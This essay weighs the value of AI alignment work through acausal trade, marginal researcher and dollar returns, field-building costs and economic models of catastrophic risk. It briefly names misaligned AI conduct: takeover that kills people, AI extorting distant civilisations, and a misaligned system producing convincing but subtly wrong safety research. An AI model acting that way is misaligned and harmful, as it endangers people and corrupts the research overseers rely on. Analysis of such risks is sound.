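A powerful AI might act on such reasoning even if people don't. It could build something a distant civilisation wants because it has worked out that the civilisation would do the same in return. It could also make threats. Greenblatt and Dai disagree about whether such trades or threats would matter more.

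Greenblatt expects trade to matter more. He guesses that it might provide half the value of a future under misaligned AI, with the AI's own activities providing the other half. He also guesses that trade might add about 10% to the value of our universe, and doubts that civilisations would extort more than 5% of usable resources from one another, though he is "wildly uncertain" about both figures. Carrying out a threat wastes resources, and he thinks a civilisation could protect itself from extortion by committing to whatever policy it would later recognise as reasonable.

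Dai is less confident that civilisations would avoid a race to make commitments before their rivals. He also worries that a misaligned AI would compete with better civilisations for influence over vulnerable AI systems elsewhere. He thinks this influence could matter more than anything that happens here, because our universe may be a small part of everything that exists. Greenblatt replied that a small universe should have correspondingly little influence, because others would care less about what its rulers do. He agreed that trade might still account for most of the value at stake if civilisations wanted very different things.

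If distant trade adds the same amount to A and U, the gain from solving alignment doesn't change. With Greenblatt's fractions and a 20% chance of takeover, the gain stays at 0.11. If an aligned civilisation would add 0.1 elsewhere and a misaligned AI would subtract 0.1, the gain rises to 0.15. If those effects were ten times as large, which is consistent with Dai's argument, the gain would be 0.51, and most of it would come from outcomes far from Earth.

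## How much does one more researcher or dollar add?

A complete solution to alignment is worth p(A − U), but a student or a donor can only add effort to a field that will carry on with or without them. Christiano told AI Impacts how he would value that effort. He would take the share of the future's value that misalignment costs, multiply it by the "elasticity" of that loss to effort, and divide by the amount of effort. The elasticity is the percentage by which the loss falls when total effort rises by 1%. If L is the loss, ε the elasticity and x the total effort in researcher-years, one more researcher-year adds

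L × ε / x.

He got his own figure of 1 part in 20,000 per person from a simpler calculation. He imagined something like a thousand people working full time for 20 years to cut the loss from 10% to 5%, and divided that 5-percentage-point cut equally among them. Each person's share covers 20 years of work, so one researcher-year adds about 1 part in 400,000.

Multiplying one part in 20,000 by A gives 1 in 30,000 if A is two thirds and 1 in 200,000 if A is 0.1, on a scale where the best feasible future is 1.

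### Average and marginal returns

Christiano's thousandth is an average, which usually overstates what the next person adds. A prospective safety researcher also used an average in a table of career values posted on a forum in 2022. The researcher assumed a 10% chance that alignment researchers would avert a disaster that would otherwise happen, then divided that by the number of alignment researchers. A commenter objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 people have. He suggested assuming instead that each doubling of the total work done to date cuts the risk by 5–10%. The researcher agreed and added a correction.

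Under the commenter's rule, each doubling of total researcher-years removes 10% of the remaining risk, so halving the risk takes about 6.6 doublings. A field that started with 210 researcher-years would reach that point at 20,000. It would then have achieved everything Christiano hoped for, but one more researcher-year would save only 1 part in 2.6 million of the future's value. A 20-year career would save about 1 part in 130,000, less than a sixth of Christiano's figure.

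Christiano defended his figure by pointing to how small the field was in 2019. But the value of an extra year of work depends on how much work the field will have done in total by the time people need the solution, and a year of work in 2019 adds no more to that total than a later year does. An early researcher is worth more than a late one only if early work has some further effect, such as steering the field or attracting other people to it.

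### Why effort might have logarithmic returns

The rule that every doubling helps equally comes from not knowing how hard the problem is. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models a problem as having a fixed difficulty D, so that people solve it once they have spent D researcher-years on it and not before. Suppose nobody knows D even to the nearest factor of ten, and every doubling between a lowest plausible value D₁ and a highest D₂ is equally likely to contain it. The chance of success after x researcher-years is then

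ln(x/D₁) / ln(D₂/D₁),

and one more researcher-year adds

1 / [x × ln(D₂/D₁)].

The table applies these formulas to a problem that might take anything from a thousand to ten million researcher-years.

| Total researcher-years | Chance of a solution | Average per researcher-year | One more researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7.5% | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 10,000 | 25% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 92,000 |
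| 100,000 | 50% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 920,000 |
| 1 million | 75% | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 9.2 million |

In the top row, the next year of work is worth more than the average year because the first thousand years had no chance of solving the problem. In the later rows, the average overstates the value of another year, and does so more as the field grows. Multiplying these chances by p(A − U) converts them to value. If p(A − U) is 0.1, one more year in a field that will do 10,000 years of work adds 1/920,000 of the value of the best feasible future.

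If the field has already done 10,000 researcher-years of work without solving alignment, then the problem takes more work than that, and the chance that the next researcher-year solves it rises from 1 in 92,000 to 1 in 69,000. If the problem may have no solution, all of these chances shrink in proportion.

The formula treats alignment as a single problem that people either solve or don't. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar result for a field made up of many problems. He assumes that their difficulties vary over several orders of magnitude and that harder problems are no more valuable than easier ones. Solving all the problems in one band of difficulty then takes about ten times the resources needed for the band below, and does about as much good.

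He also tested this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. If researchers work on all of them in parallel, extra effort is about a quarter as productive after 1,000 units of work as it was after 200. The logarithmic rule predicts a fifth. The rule fits less well near the beginning or end of a field, or when one discovery matters far more than all the others. Alignment could be such a case. Extra effort could also become more productive for a while if a field needs a fixed amount of routine work before anything else produces results.

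### An early calculator

*How much does work in AI safety help the world* presents an online tool from 2015, built on a method of Cotton-Barratt's. It asks for three guesses:

- the total existential risk from advanced AI, allowing for all the safety work people will do
- the share of the bad outcomes that doubling the safety community would avert
- the size of that community by the time risky systems exist.

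If returns are logarithmic, someone who answers 10%, 10% and 10,000 people should conclude that joining the field has about a 1 in 690,000 chance of averting a catastrophe.

The tool's makers also suggested comparing a career in AI safety with an average person's share of influence over the future. Fewer than ten billion people are alive, and together they may have a great deal of influence. If the career has much less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting catastrophe, there are probably better ways to use one's share. This is a very low bar, since anyone able to become an AI researcher has more influence than the average person. An alignment career could clear this bar and still be a poor choice among the careers open to such a person.

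One commenter thought that the final size of the field was the wrong measure because work done now is the most valuable per person, and some work can't be split among more people later. The reply was that this probably changes the answer by less than a factor of ten.

### Counting in microdooms

Some forum writers measure a career's impact in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. If catastrophe means losing everything, Christiano's 1 in 20,000 is 50 microdooms.

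A set of toy models gives almost exactly the same number. It assumes that 350 people work on AI safety, that 100,000 would be ideal, and that reaching the ideal size would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, with logarithmic returns. The next career then averts 49 microdooms. The result depends heavily on the size of the field. With 1,100 people, close to a 2025 count, the model gives 16 microdooms, and with 10,000 it gives 1.7.

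In another of these models, the 350 people lower the risk by 10 percentage points, and a tenth of them produce nine tenths of that reduction. The median researcher then averts 31 microdooms, and the mean is 286. A newcomer who can't predict how good they will be should use the mean, because most of their expected value comes from the small chance that they will be outstanding. However, the mean is again an average, 10 points divided by 350 people, and the next person may add less. In the logarithmic model, the 350 people also lower the risk by about 10 points, but the next one adds only 49 microdooms.

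### From researchers to dollars

A donor can convert these figures to value per dollar by dividing by the cost of a researcher. A participant in the forum discussion *Quant model for AI safety donations* lists several estimates. The Oxford Prioritisation Project put the cost of a MIRI researcher at $1.8 million over a career (range $1 million to $3 million). The careers organisation 80,000 Hours implicitly used about $100,000 per worker per year. In a 2018 survey, organisations in the effective altruism movement valued a junior hire at $450,000 and a senior one at $3 million over three years. These values reflect what the organisations would give up to keep someone, which can be far more than they pay.

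The Oxford Prioritisation Project was a small research group that spent January to May 2017 deciding how to give away £10,000. Sittler and Jacob L found in *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review* that the project had less impact than they expected but produced useful quantitative models. The project's model of donations to MIRI measured the value of the far future in life-years, adjusted for wellbeing and converted to human equivalents.

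If a career costs $1.8 million, Christiano's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per career means that each dollar adds 1 part in 36 billion of the future's value. The version with diminishing returns, 1 in 130,000 per career, gives about 1 part in 240 billion per dollar.

Rethink Priorities built a software tool that compares spending across causes, including projects to reduce existential risk. Its default settings for a small alignment project give a 96.4% chance of no effect and a 70% chance that any effect is good. The project therefore has about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm, and a small change in either figure could eliminate much of its expected value.

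### Alignment against mushrooms

The cost-effectiveness of alignment work is easier to interpret when compared with that of another way to reduce risk. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares AI safety work with preparing to feed everyone if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. Resilient foods, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas, need little or no sunlight.

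The comparison uses one model for food and another for AI, the latter adapted from the Oxford Prioritisation Project's model of MIRI. Both measure benefits as a percentage of humanity's long-run potential, which avoids estimating how many people will ever live. Each uncertain input is a range of values. A computer draws a value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this 32,000 times.

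Anders Sandberg, a co-author, supplied one set of inputs. These are his 90% ranges for the food model, assuming a full-scale war between the United States and Russia.

| Input | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war per year | 0.02% | 1.5% |
| Loss of humanity's long-run potential if it happens | 5% | 10% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would prevent | 10% | 50% |
| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 30 | 150 |
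| Cost | $10 million | $100 million |

Taking the geometric midpoint of each range (the square root of the two ends multiplied together) gives a 0.17% yearly chance of war for 67 years, a 7% loss if war happens, and a 22% reduction in that loss from preparation. Preparation then saves about 0.18% of the future's value for $32 million, or 1 part in 17 billion per dollar. That is about twice as much per dollar as Christiano's figure for alignment at $1.8 million per researcher, and 14 times as much as the version with diminishing returns. Using marginal instead of average returns for alignment therefore changes the comparison by a factor of about seven, much more than the twofold difference between food and alignment on the first calculation.

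With Sandberg's inputs, Denkenberger and colleagues are about 95% confident that the 100 millionth dollar for resilient foods would do more good than money for AI safety, and 99% confident that the next dollar would. With inputs based partly on a survey of risk researchers, the figures are about 86% and 99%. The published version of *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* gives 84% and 98% for the survey-based inputs. These percentages are the share of simulated cases in which resilient foods do more good, not a measure of how much more good they do.

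*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) had made the same comparison for preparing to survive without electricity. Both of its models gave about 99% confidence for the next dollar. For the 30 millionth dollar, one model gave 88% and the other 50%.

The difference in value between the next dollar and the 100 millionth is the most persuasive part of these results. Hardly anyone was working on resilient foods, so the cheapest and most useful work was still available, whereas AI safety already had substantial funding. But some of the authors work for an organisation that promotes resilient foods, and they warn that uncertainty about the models themselves greatly reduces their confidence. They also assume that preparing resilient foods would provide decades of protection. If advanced AI arrived in five years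 and made that preparation unnecessary or useless, only five of the 67 years in the calculation above would count, and the benefit would fall by more than 90%.

### Paying for more researchers

A donor can also pay for programmes that draw other people into the field. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned models that estimate how many extra research-years each such programme produces. One research-year is a year's work by a research scientist of standard ability on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. A student's year might count as less than one research-year, and a year on a more relevant topic might count as more.

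| Programme | Cost | Extra research-years | Research-years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a programme for students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Competition to detect hidden behaviour in AI models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at the AI conference NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

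On these figures, the social event produced research for about $35 per research-year, at most a thousandth of a scientist's annual salary. Part of the gap is plausible, because the guests already had jobs and someone else was paying them. But the 150 research-years are an estimate of how much the party changed what its guests worked on, which is very hard to observe. A donor also couldn't spend $1 million on 190 such parties and expect 29,000 research-years, since the same people would come to most of them.

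The ranking of student programmes depends on when research is most valuable. The Center for AI Safety treats research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay, because early researchers can shape a young field. At that rate, one research-year today is worth six research-years in eight years' time, about when today's third-year undergraduates would finish a PhD. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, because it needs more advanced AI systems to study, one research-year today is worth only 0.23 of a research-year then. Relative to research today, the student's future research is worth 26 times as much under the second view as under the first.

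The unit also leaves out work by people who don't do research, such as politicians, lobbyists and military leaders, even if that work determines whether companies use what researchers find.

### Two estimates from April 2026

In April 2026, a first-year university student published a calculator to help him choose between working on AI safety and earning money to give away. He tried to make every assumption cautious. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.75% and assumed that each doubling of research removes 5% of that risk. He also assumed he would graduate in 2029 and work for 3.6 years before artificial general intelligence arrived. New researchers produce less than experienced ones, so he counted this as 1.7 years of standard work, out of about 15,000 for the whole field. He then counted only 30% of the benefit, because he assumed other people would have done much of the work without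 him.

The calculator counts about 90 billion people as at stake, including future generations but discounting each for the chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity first. It compares the result with donations, at $4,000 per life saved, to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to help people in poor countries. By this measure, the short career was worth $13.6 million. He would have to donate about $5.1 million every year to do as much good, because he expected AI to make some of the charities' work redundant.

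At $4,000 per life, $13.6 million is equivalent to 3,400 lives, which implies a 1 in 26 million chance of saving the 90 billion. Putting the inputs he lists into the logarithmic formula gives only about half that chance.

A larger error came to light in May. The student had attributed the 0.75% risk to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, but a member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. He had also cited a January 2026 forecast from the group of when AI would arrive, but that forecast didn't exist, and the real one dated from 2023. He had used an AI model to find sources and couldn't say where the 0.75% had come from. The result is proportional to the risk, so changing only this input to 25% multiplies the result by 33, from $13.6 million to about $450 million. The student left the article unchanged and said he endorsed it only as a picture of what sceptical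 assumptions imply. It still works as a deliberately low estimate, but not as one based on a respected forecast.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, posted on the forum LessWrong two days before the calculator appeared, starts instead from the years of life that extinction would destroy. It gives a low and a median estimate.

| Input or result | Low estimate | Median estimate |
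|---|---|---|
| Years until extinction | 30 | 10 |
| Years of life at stake | 83 billion | 500 billion |
| What the field achieves | 1% chance of a 1% reduction in risk | 50% chance of a 5% reduction |
| Researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Length of the work | 20 years | 5 years |
| Years of life saved per year of work | about 40 | 1 million |

On the low estimate, a researcher saves about one life a year, slightly fewer than someone who gives £3,000 a year to an effective charity. On the median estimate, a researcher saves a life every five minutes, and a donor would need to give £62.5 million a year to match that. The two results differ by a factor of about 25,000, of which a factor of 250 comes from guesses about what the field achieves. Those guesses have the least evidence behind them.

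The calculation multiplies the 5% reduction in risk by the years of life at stake, which is correct only if 5% means five percentage points. If it means 5% of a 20% risk, the results are five times too high. The calculation also divides the field's achievement by the number of researchers, so it gives the average value of a researcher rather than the value of one more.

The table below puts these estimates in microdooms. For Christiano, a microdoom is a millionth of the future's value.

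| Estimate | Per person | Years of work | Per researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, divided equally | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Christiano, at 10% per doubling | 7.6 | 20 | 0.38 |
| Student's calculator, 0.75% risk | 0.04 | 3.6 | 0.01 |
| Student's calculator, 25% risk | 1.3 | 3.6 | 0.35 |
| LessWrong, low | 0.01 | 20 | 0.0005 |
| LessWrong, median | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The corrected calculator and the adjusted version of Christiano's estimate give nearly the same result, partly by coincidence. The calculator starts from a much higher risk, but then assigns a smaller contribution to a beginner and subtracts 70% for what others would have done anyway.

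### What would have happened anyway

The 30% in the student's calculator is a guess, and he doubts that anyone could measure the true figure. If an organisation would otherwise have hired someone equally good, taking the job adds little directly, although the other applicant is then free to do something else useful. The student cites figures from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, as evidence that newcomers aren't fully replaceable. Applications to the programme grow by a factor of 1.8 each year, while the number of people doing research grows by a factor of 1.25. But if applicants are multiplying faster than positions, a typical applicant seems easier to replace, and the shortage seems to be of people who can supervise them or start new organisations.

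Discoveries can be replaceable too. A researcher who finds something a year before others would have makes it available one year earlier. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years. The chance that it arrives during that extra year is one in ten. In the other nine years, AI arrives either before the researcher finds the result or after others would have found it, so the earlier discovery makes no difference unless other work has built on it in the meantime.

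People might also avoid a takeover even if the alignment field hardly grows, and *Success without dignity* argues that there is a real chance of this. An extra researcher makes no difference in those futures. But a forecast of the remaining risk already excludes those futures, so someone who starts from such a forecast shouldn't deduct them again.

Safety research might also do harm by making AI easier to sell, a possibility that one commenter thought was the biggest omission from the student's calculator. If doubling the field has a 90% chance of lowering the risk by 10% and a 10% chance of raising it by 10%, the expected reduction is 8%. The expected value changes little unless harm is fairly likely or much larger than the benefit.

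### Working before the deadline

How much a year of work adds also depends on when advanced AI arrives. The Global Priorities Project planned to model this. Its view was that direct safety work is better if human-level AI is close, while theory and building the field are better if it is far away.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) compares work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the following 50 years. If returns are logarithmic, extra work is worth more when people will do less work in total. The relative value of work for early AI is therefore the product of three ratios: how likely early AI is compared with late AI, how relevant today's work would be to early AI compared with late AI, and how much total work people will do if AI comes late compared with early.

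He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as work aimed at late AI, even though the researchers thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely. Only the people already working could prepare for early AI, while a large field would have decades to prepare for late AI.

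That calculation assumes that today's work doesn't lead to more work later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, in which the field grows exponentially and a 1% boost now means 1% more work forever. The result then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median researcher thought people had done three times as much for late AI, so the result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work for late AI about 50% more valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two results.

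The 20 years in his article end in 2035. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in the field, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2033. If early AI is now three times as likely as late AI, and the other median estimates still hold, work aimed at early AI is 45 times as valuable as work aimed at late AI on the first assumption, and nine times on the second. The other estimates have probably changed too, because far more people now work on the early case than anyone expected in 2015. Even so, both assumptions now favour work aimed at early AI.

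The sooner advanced AI arrives, the less people who still need training can contribute. The student would have 3.6 working years if it arrives in 2033, but none if it arrives in 2029. The earlier date makes each year of work by an experienced researcher who can start immediately more valuable, because that year is a larger share of a smaller total.

### When AI systems do the research

All these models count human researchers, but AI systems may soon do much of the work. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research by July 2026. *Large Language Letters 04/12/2026* (zkiihne, 2026), an automatically drafted newsletter, reports that Cotra expects a "crunch time" of six to eighteen months when AI automates much of research and development but is not yet uncontrollably superintelligent. She sees a choice in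 that period between using AI's research abilities for things like safety and pandemic defence and using them to make AI still more capable.

If AI systems do the same work as people, they make an extra year of human research much less valuable. Take the field from the start of the section, with 20,000 researcher-years done and a 5% loss left to prevent. Suppose AI systems add the equivalent of 180,000 more. If each doubling of total work cuts the remaining loss by 10%, the loss falls to 3.5%, and the value of one more researcher-year falls from 1 in 2.6 million to 1 in 37 million.

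The value of a dollar changes differently, because AI research may also be far cheaper. If a researcher-year of AI work cost a twentieth as much as a human one, a dollar would buy 20 times as much work. Each unit of that work would be worth about a fourteenth as much as before, so the dollar would achieve about 1.4 times as much. Donors who expect a larger fall in price have a reason to save some of their money for that period, provided they could still spend it usefully in a few months.

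But people may do different work from the AI systems. They might find ways to check AI-written research, decide which questions to give it, or persuade companies to spend computing power on safety. Let H be the human effort, M the effort of AI systems, and q the share of the AI effort that is relevant and trustworthy. Total useful effort is then

H + qM.

With H at 20,000, M at 360,000 and q at 0.5, the total is 200,000, as before. A year of direct research adds one researcher-year to that total, while a year spent raising q from 0.500 to 0.501 adds 360 researcher-years, worth about 1 part in 100,000 of the future's value.

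This kind of work is worth most when q is low. If nobody could trust anything the AI systems produced, the useful total would be only 20,000, and each researcher-year recovered from them would again be worth 1 in 2.6 million. A misaligned system might make q negative by producing convincing research that was subtly wrong, and then more AI effort would increase the risk. AI systems can safely take over alignment research only once people have solved enough of alignment to rely on the results.

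## What is alignment worth if far-future people are left out?

A misaligned AI takeover would kill people alive today, as well as deprive humanity of the use of distant galaxies. If the chance of takeover is 20% and a takeover would kill half of the people alive, as Greenblatt expects, each person has a 10% chance of dying in one. Removing that risk is worth something even to someone who gives the far future no weight, or who accepts Barnett's argument that misaligned AI would use it about as well as people would.

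### The price of a small risk

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. Government agencies estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by observing what they spend on things like smoke alarms and how much extra pay they require for dangerous jobs. US agencies use figures of around $10 million or slightly more.

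There are about 330 million Americans. Cutting each one's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points saves 330,000 lives on average, which is worth $3.3 trillion at $10 million a life.

The same multiplication doesn't work for large risks. It puts the value of removing a 10% risk at $1 million per person, about 12 times America's annual output per person, which hardly anyone could pay. People can buy a little safety with money they would barely miss, but each further payment means giving up something they need more.

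Economists handle this with a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each level of consumption is. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

Here c is consumption, with today's US average set to 1, and death has a utility of 0. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the function becomes ū + ln c. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. This ratio comes from valuing 40 remaining years of life at $10 million, or $250,000 a year, and dividing by average annual consumption of about $40,000. When γ is 2, the function is 7 − 1/c.

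The table uses this function to calculate what share of consumption someone would give up every year, for life, to avoid a single immediate risk of death.

| Risk avoided | Simple multiplication | With u(c) = 7 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 120% | 54.5% |

Multiplication works well for risks up to about 1%. It overstates the value of removing a 10% risk by more than half, and for a 20% risk it gives an amount larger than people have. By the better method, an average American would still give up over a third of their lifetime consumption to remove a 10% risk.

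### What a government could justify today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more spending to prevent global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to put the risk at about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. That gives an American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

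"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" proposes a package that includes monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, at a cost of less than $400 billion over ten years. It estimates that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe might kill five people in nine, this would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

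Shulman and Thornley chose these inputs to be cautious. They consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are 20 times the cost.

The 0.1 points are a judgement about the whole package, so the calculation doesn't show that the AI part is worth its cost. But that part costs at most $10 billion, and on the cautious inputs it would be worth funding if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe within the decade. Estimates of what researchers achieve are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, but most imply a chance well above that.

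Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to the longtermist one, which "overshoots". If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would reject such a policy. They also think a longtermist policy would reduce existential risk only slightly more than one based on cost-benefit analysis, because the best projects pass both tests and later projects have less risk left to remove. For example, if safer laboratories and early detection would each halve the risk from engineered pathogens, whichever comes second removes only half as much risk as the first.

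How much a longtermist policy would add depends on how fast the returns to alignment work diminish. If each doubling of effort removes 10% of the remaining risk, as in the rule applied to Christiano's estimate, a government that did eight times as much work would remove a further 27% of the remaining risk, which is more than a slight gain to someone who cares about the far future.

Some projects, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, do almost nothing for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund these only as far as citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If each American would give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year. Refuges would probably help less against a hostile superintelligence than against a pandemic.

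### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Advanced AI could also make people much richer, so avoiding it has a cost. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, society can run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year it runs. Running it for one more year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value is six today, and the AI should run until it reaches g/δ, which is ten.

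If γ is 1, the value of life rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold before the value of life reaches ten. This takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the value of life reaches ten when consumption is only 57% higher, so society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% chance of extinction each year, g/δ is five. That is below the starting value of life, which is six, so society should never switch the AI on.

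The two results differ so much because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With the function 7 − 1/c, infinite wealth would raise utility only from 6 to just under 7, so someone with these preferences should never accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death for money. The benefits of extra years of life are not limited by this ceiling. Jones finds that if AI also lowers ordinary mortality, large existential risks can be worth taking. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* weakens the case for high risks by allowing the economy to grow without AI and society to pause to work on safety.

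The value of solving alignment depends on these thresholds. If the risk is above the acceptable level and society can refrain from building the AI, the value of a solution is the wealth and health that people would otherwise have gone without. It doesn't save anyone from extinction, because the AI wouldn't have been built without it. If competition means that someone will build the AI regardless, the value also includes the lives the solution saves.

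*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a much more cautious result with a similar model. It compares an economy that grows by 1.75% a year under human control with one that grows by 30% a year once AI makes all the important decisions. If the AI turns out to be misaligned, everyone dies at once. The utility function is (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1−θ), where θ plays the role of γ, and the future is discounted at 3% a year.

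| θ | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (their baseline) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

They also calculate that with θ at 1.5, a society should accept certain extinction in exchange for this growth only if extinction were at least 196 years away.

The 0.28% depends heavily on how good the model assumes life is today. Their results imply that consumption starts at about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. With θ at 1.5, people already have more than 99% of the highest possible utility, so growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Lowering that value to six, with everything else unchanged, raises the highest acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The case for building such AI only when it is almost perfectly safe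 therefore relies on a value of life about 70 times higher than the one American agencies use.

Growiec and Prettner also ask what people would pay to remove the risk if they couldn't stop AI development. With θ at 1, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. This is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because the economy would be growing by 30% a year and people would be back at their starting consumption after about seven years. The figure is what safety would be worth if money could buy it. A government can't use it alone to decide how much to spend, because that depends on how much risk each dollar removes.

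### How much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, includes the effect of spending. His starting point is the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of around 0.3%. In his model, society spends x on safety over a period of T years, and the chance of extinction at the end is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

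Jones gives no weight to future generations. In the model, δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how effective spending is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half and T is ten years. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk.

He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with a range of values for the uncertain inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations, but it was zero in a third of them.

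The 15.8% figure is too high on Jones's own assumptions. By his figures, removing all of the removable risk is worth about 60% of one year's GDP, or 6% a year for ten years, so removing two thirds of it can't be worth 15.8% a year. The mistake seems to be that the March 2025 version of the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but measures spending in ten-year periods, which makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should.

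Correcting this has the same effect on the result as dividing the risk by ten. The best amount of spending is then zero if the risk is 1%, 8.3% of GDP if it is 5%, 15.8% if it is 10%, and 23.2% if it is 20%. The recommendation to spend heavily therefore still holds if the risk is as high as safety researchers commonly estimate, but not if it is 1%.

Counting even one future generation makes a large difference. Jones also considers a society that cares about one such generation, equal in size to the present population. With the units corrected and a 1% risk, this raises the best amount to spend from zero to about 5% of GDP.

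The result of zero also depends on what the model assumes about the first dollars spent. In Jones's baseline, reducing a 1% risk by 0.1 percentage points costs about $9 trillion, more than 20 times the price of Shulman and Thornley's whole package. His formula excludes the possibility of a few cheap and very effective projects. If such projects exist, as they usually do in a neglected field, a government should fund them even when the risk is low.

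### When only existing people count

Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be better or worse only for people who exist, or who will exist whatever we do. On such person-affecting views, it is no loss if future generations never exist. But delaying superintelligent AI is very harmful on these views, because about 170,000 people die every day and the AI might be able to cure most of what kills them.

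Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out when to launch such an AI if only existing people matter. He doesn't endorse this as the whole truth about ethics, and leaves out the far future on purpose. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the yearly chance of death would be about 0.07%, and people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching at once gives a longer life expectancy than never launching if

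(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that the AI kills everyone. This holds for any x below 97%.

That threshold is only the point at which life expectancy breaks even, and it depends on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added just 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. If people discount future years at 3%, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and the 40 years are worth about 18, so the threshold falls to 44%.

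People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. The average person has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying during a year's wait, so waiting is worthwhile only if a year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by more than about a fortieth, in relative terms. Suppose the risk of failure is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. After one year it is 18%, and the chance of success has risen from 80% to 82%, a relative increase of almost exactly a fortieth. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays, without discounting.

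| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Faster progress in alignment can therefore lengthen or shorten the best delay. The best delay is longest when progress is moderate, because waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime if progress is very slow, and the work is soon finished if progress is very fast. If alignment were completely solved, it would be best to launch immediately.

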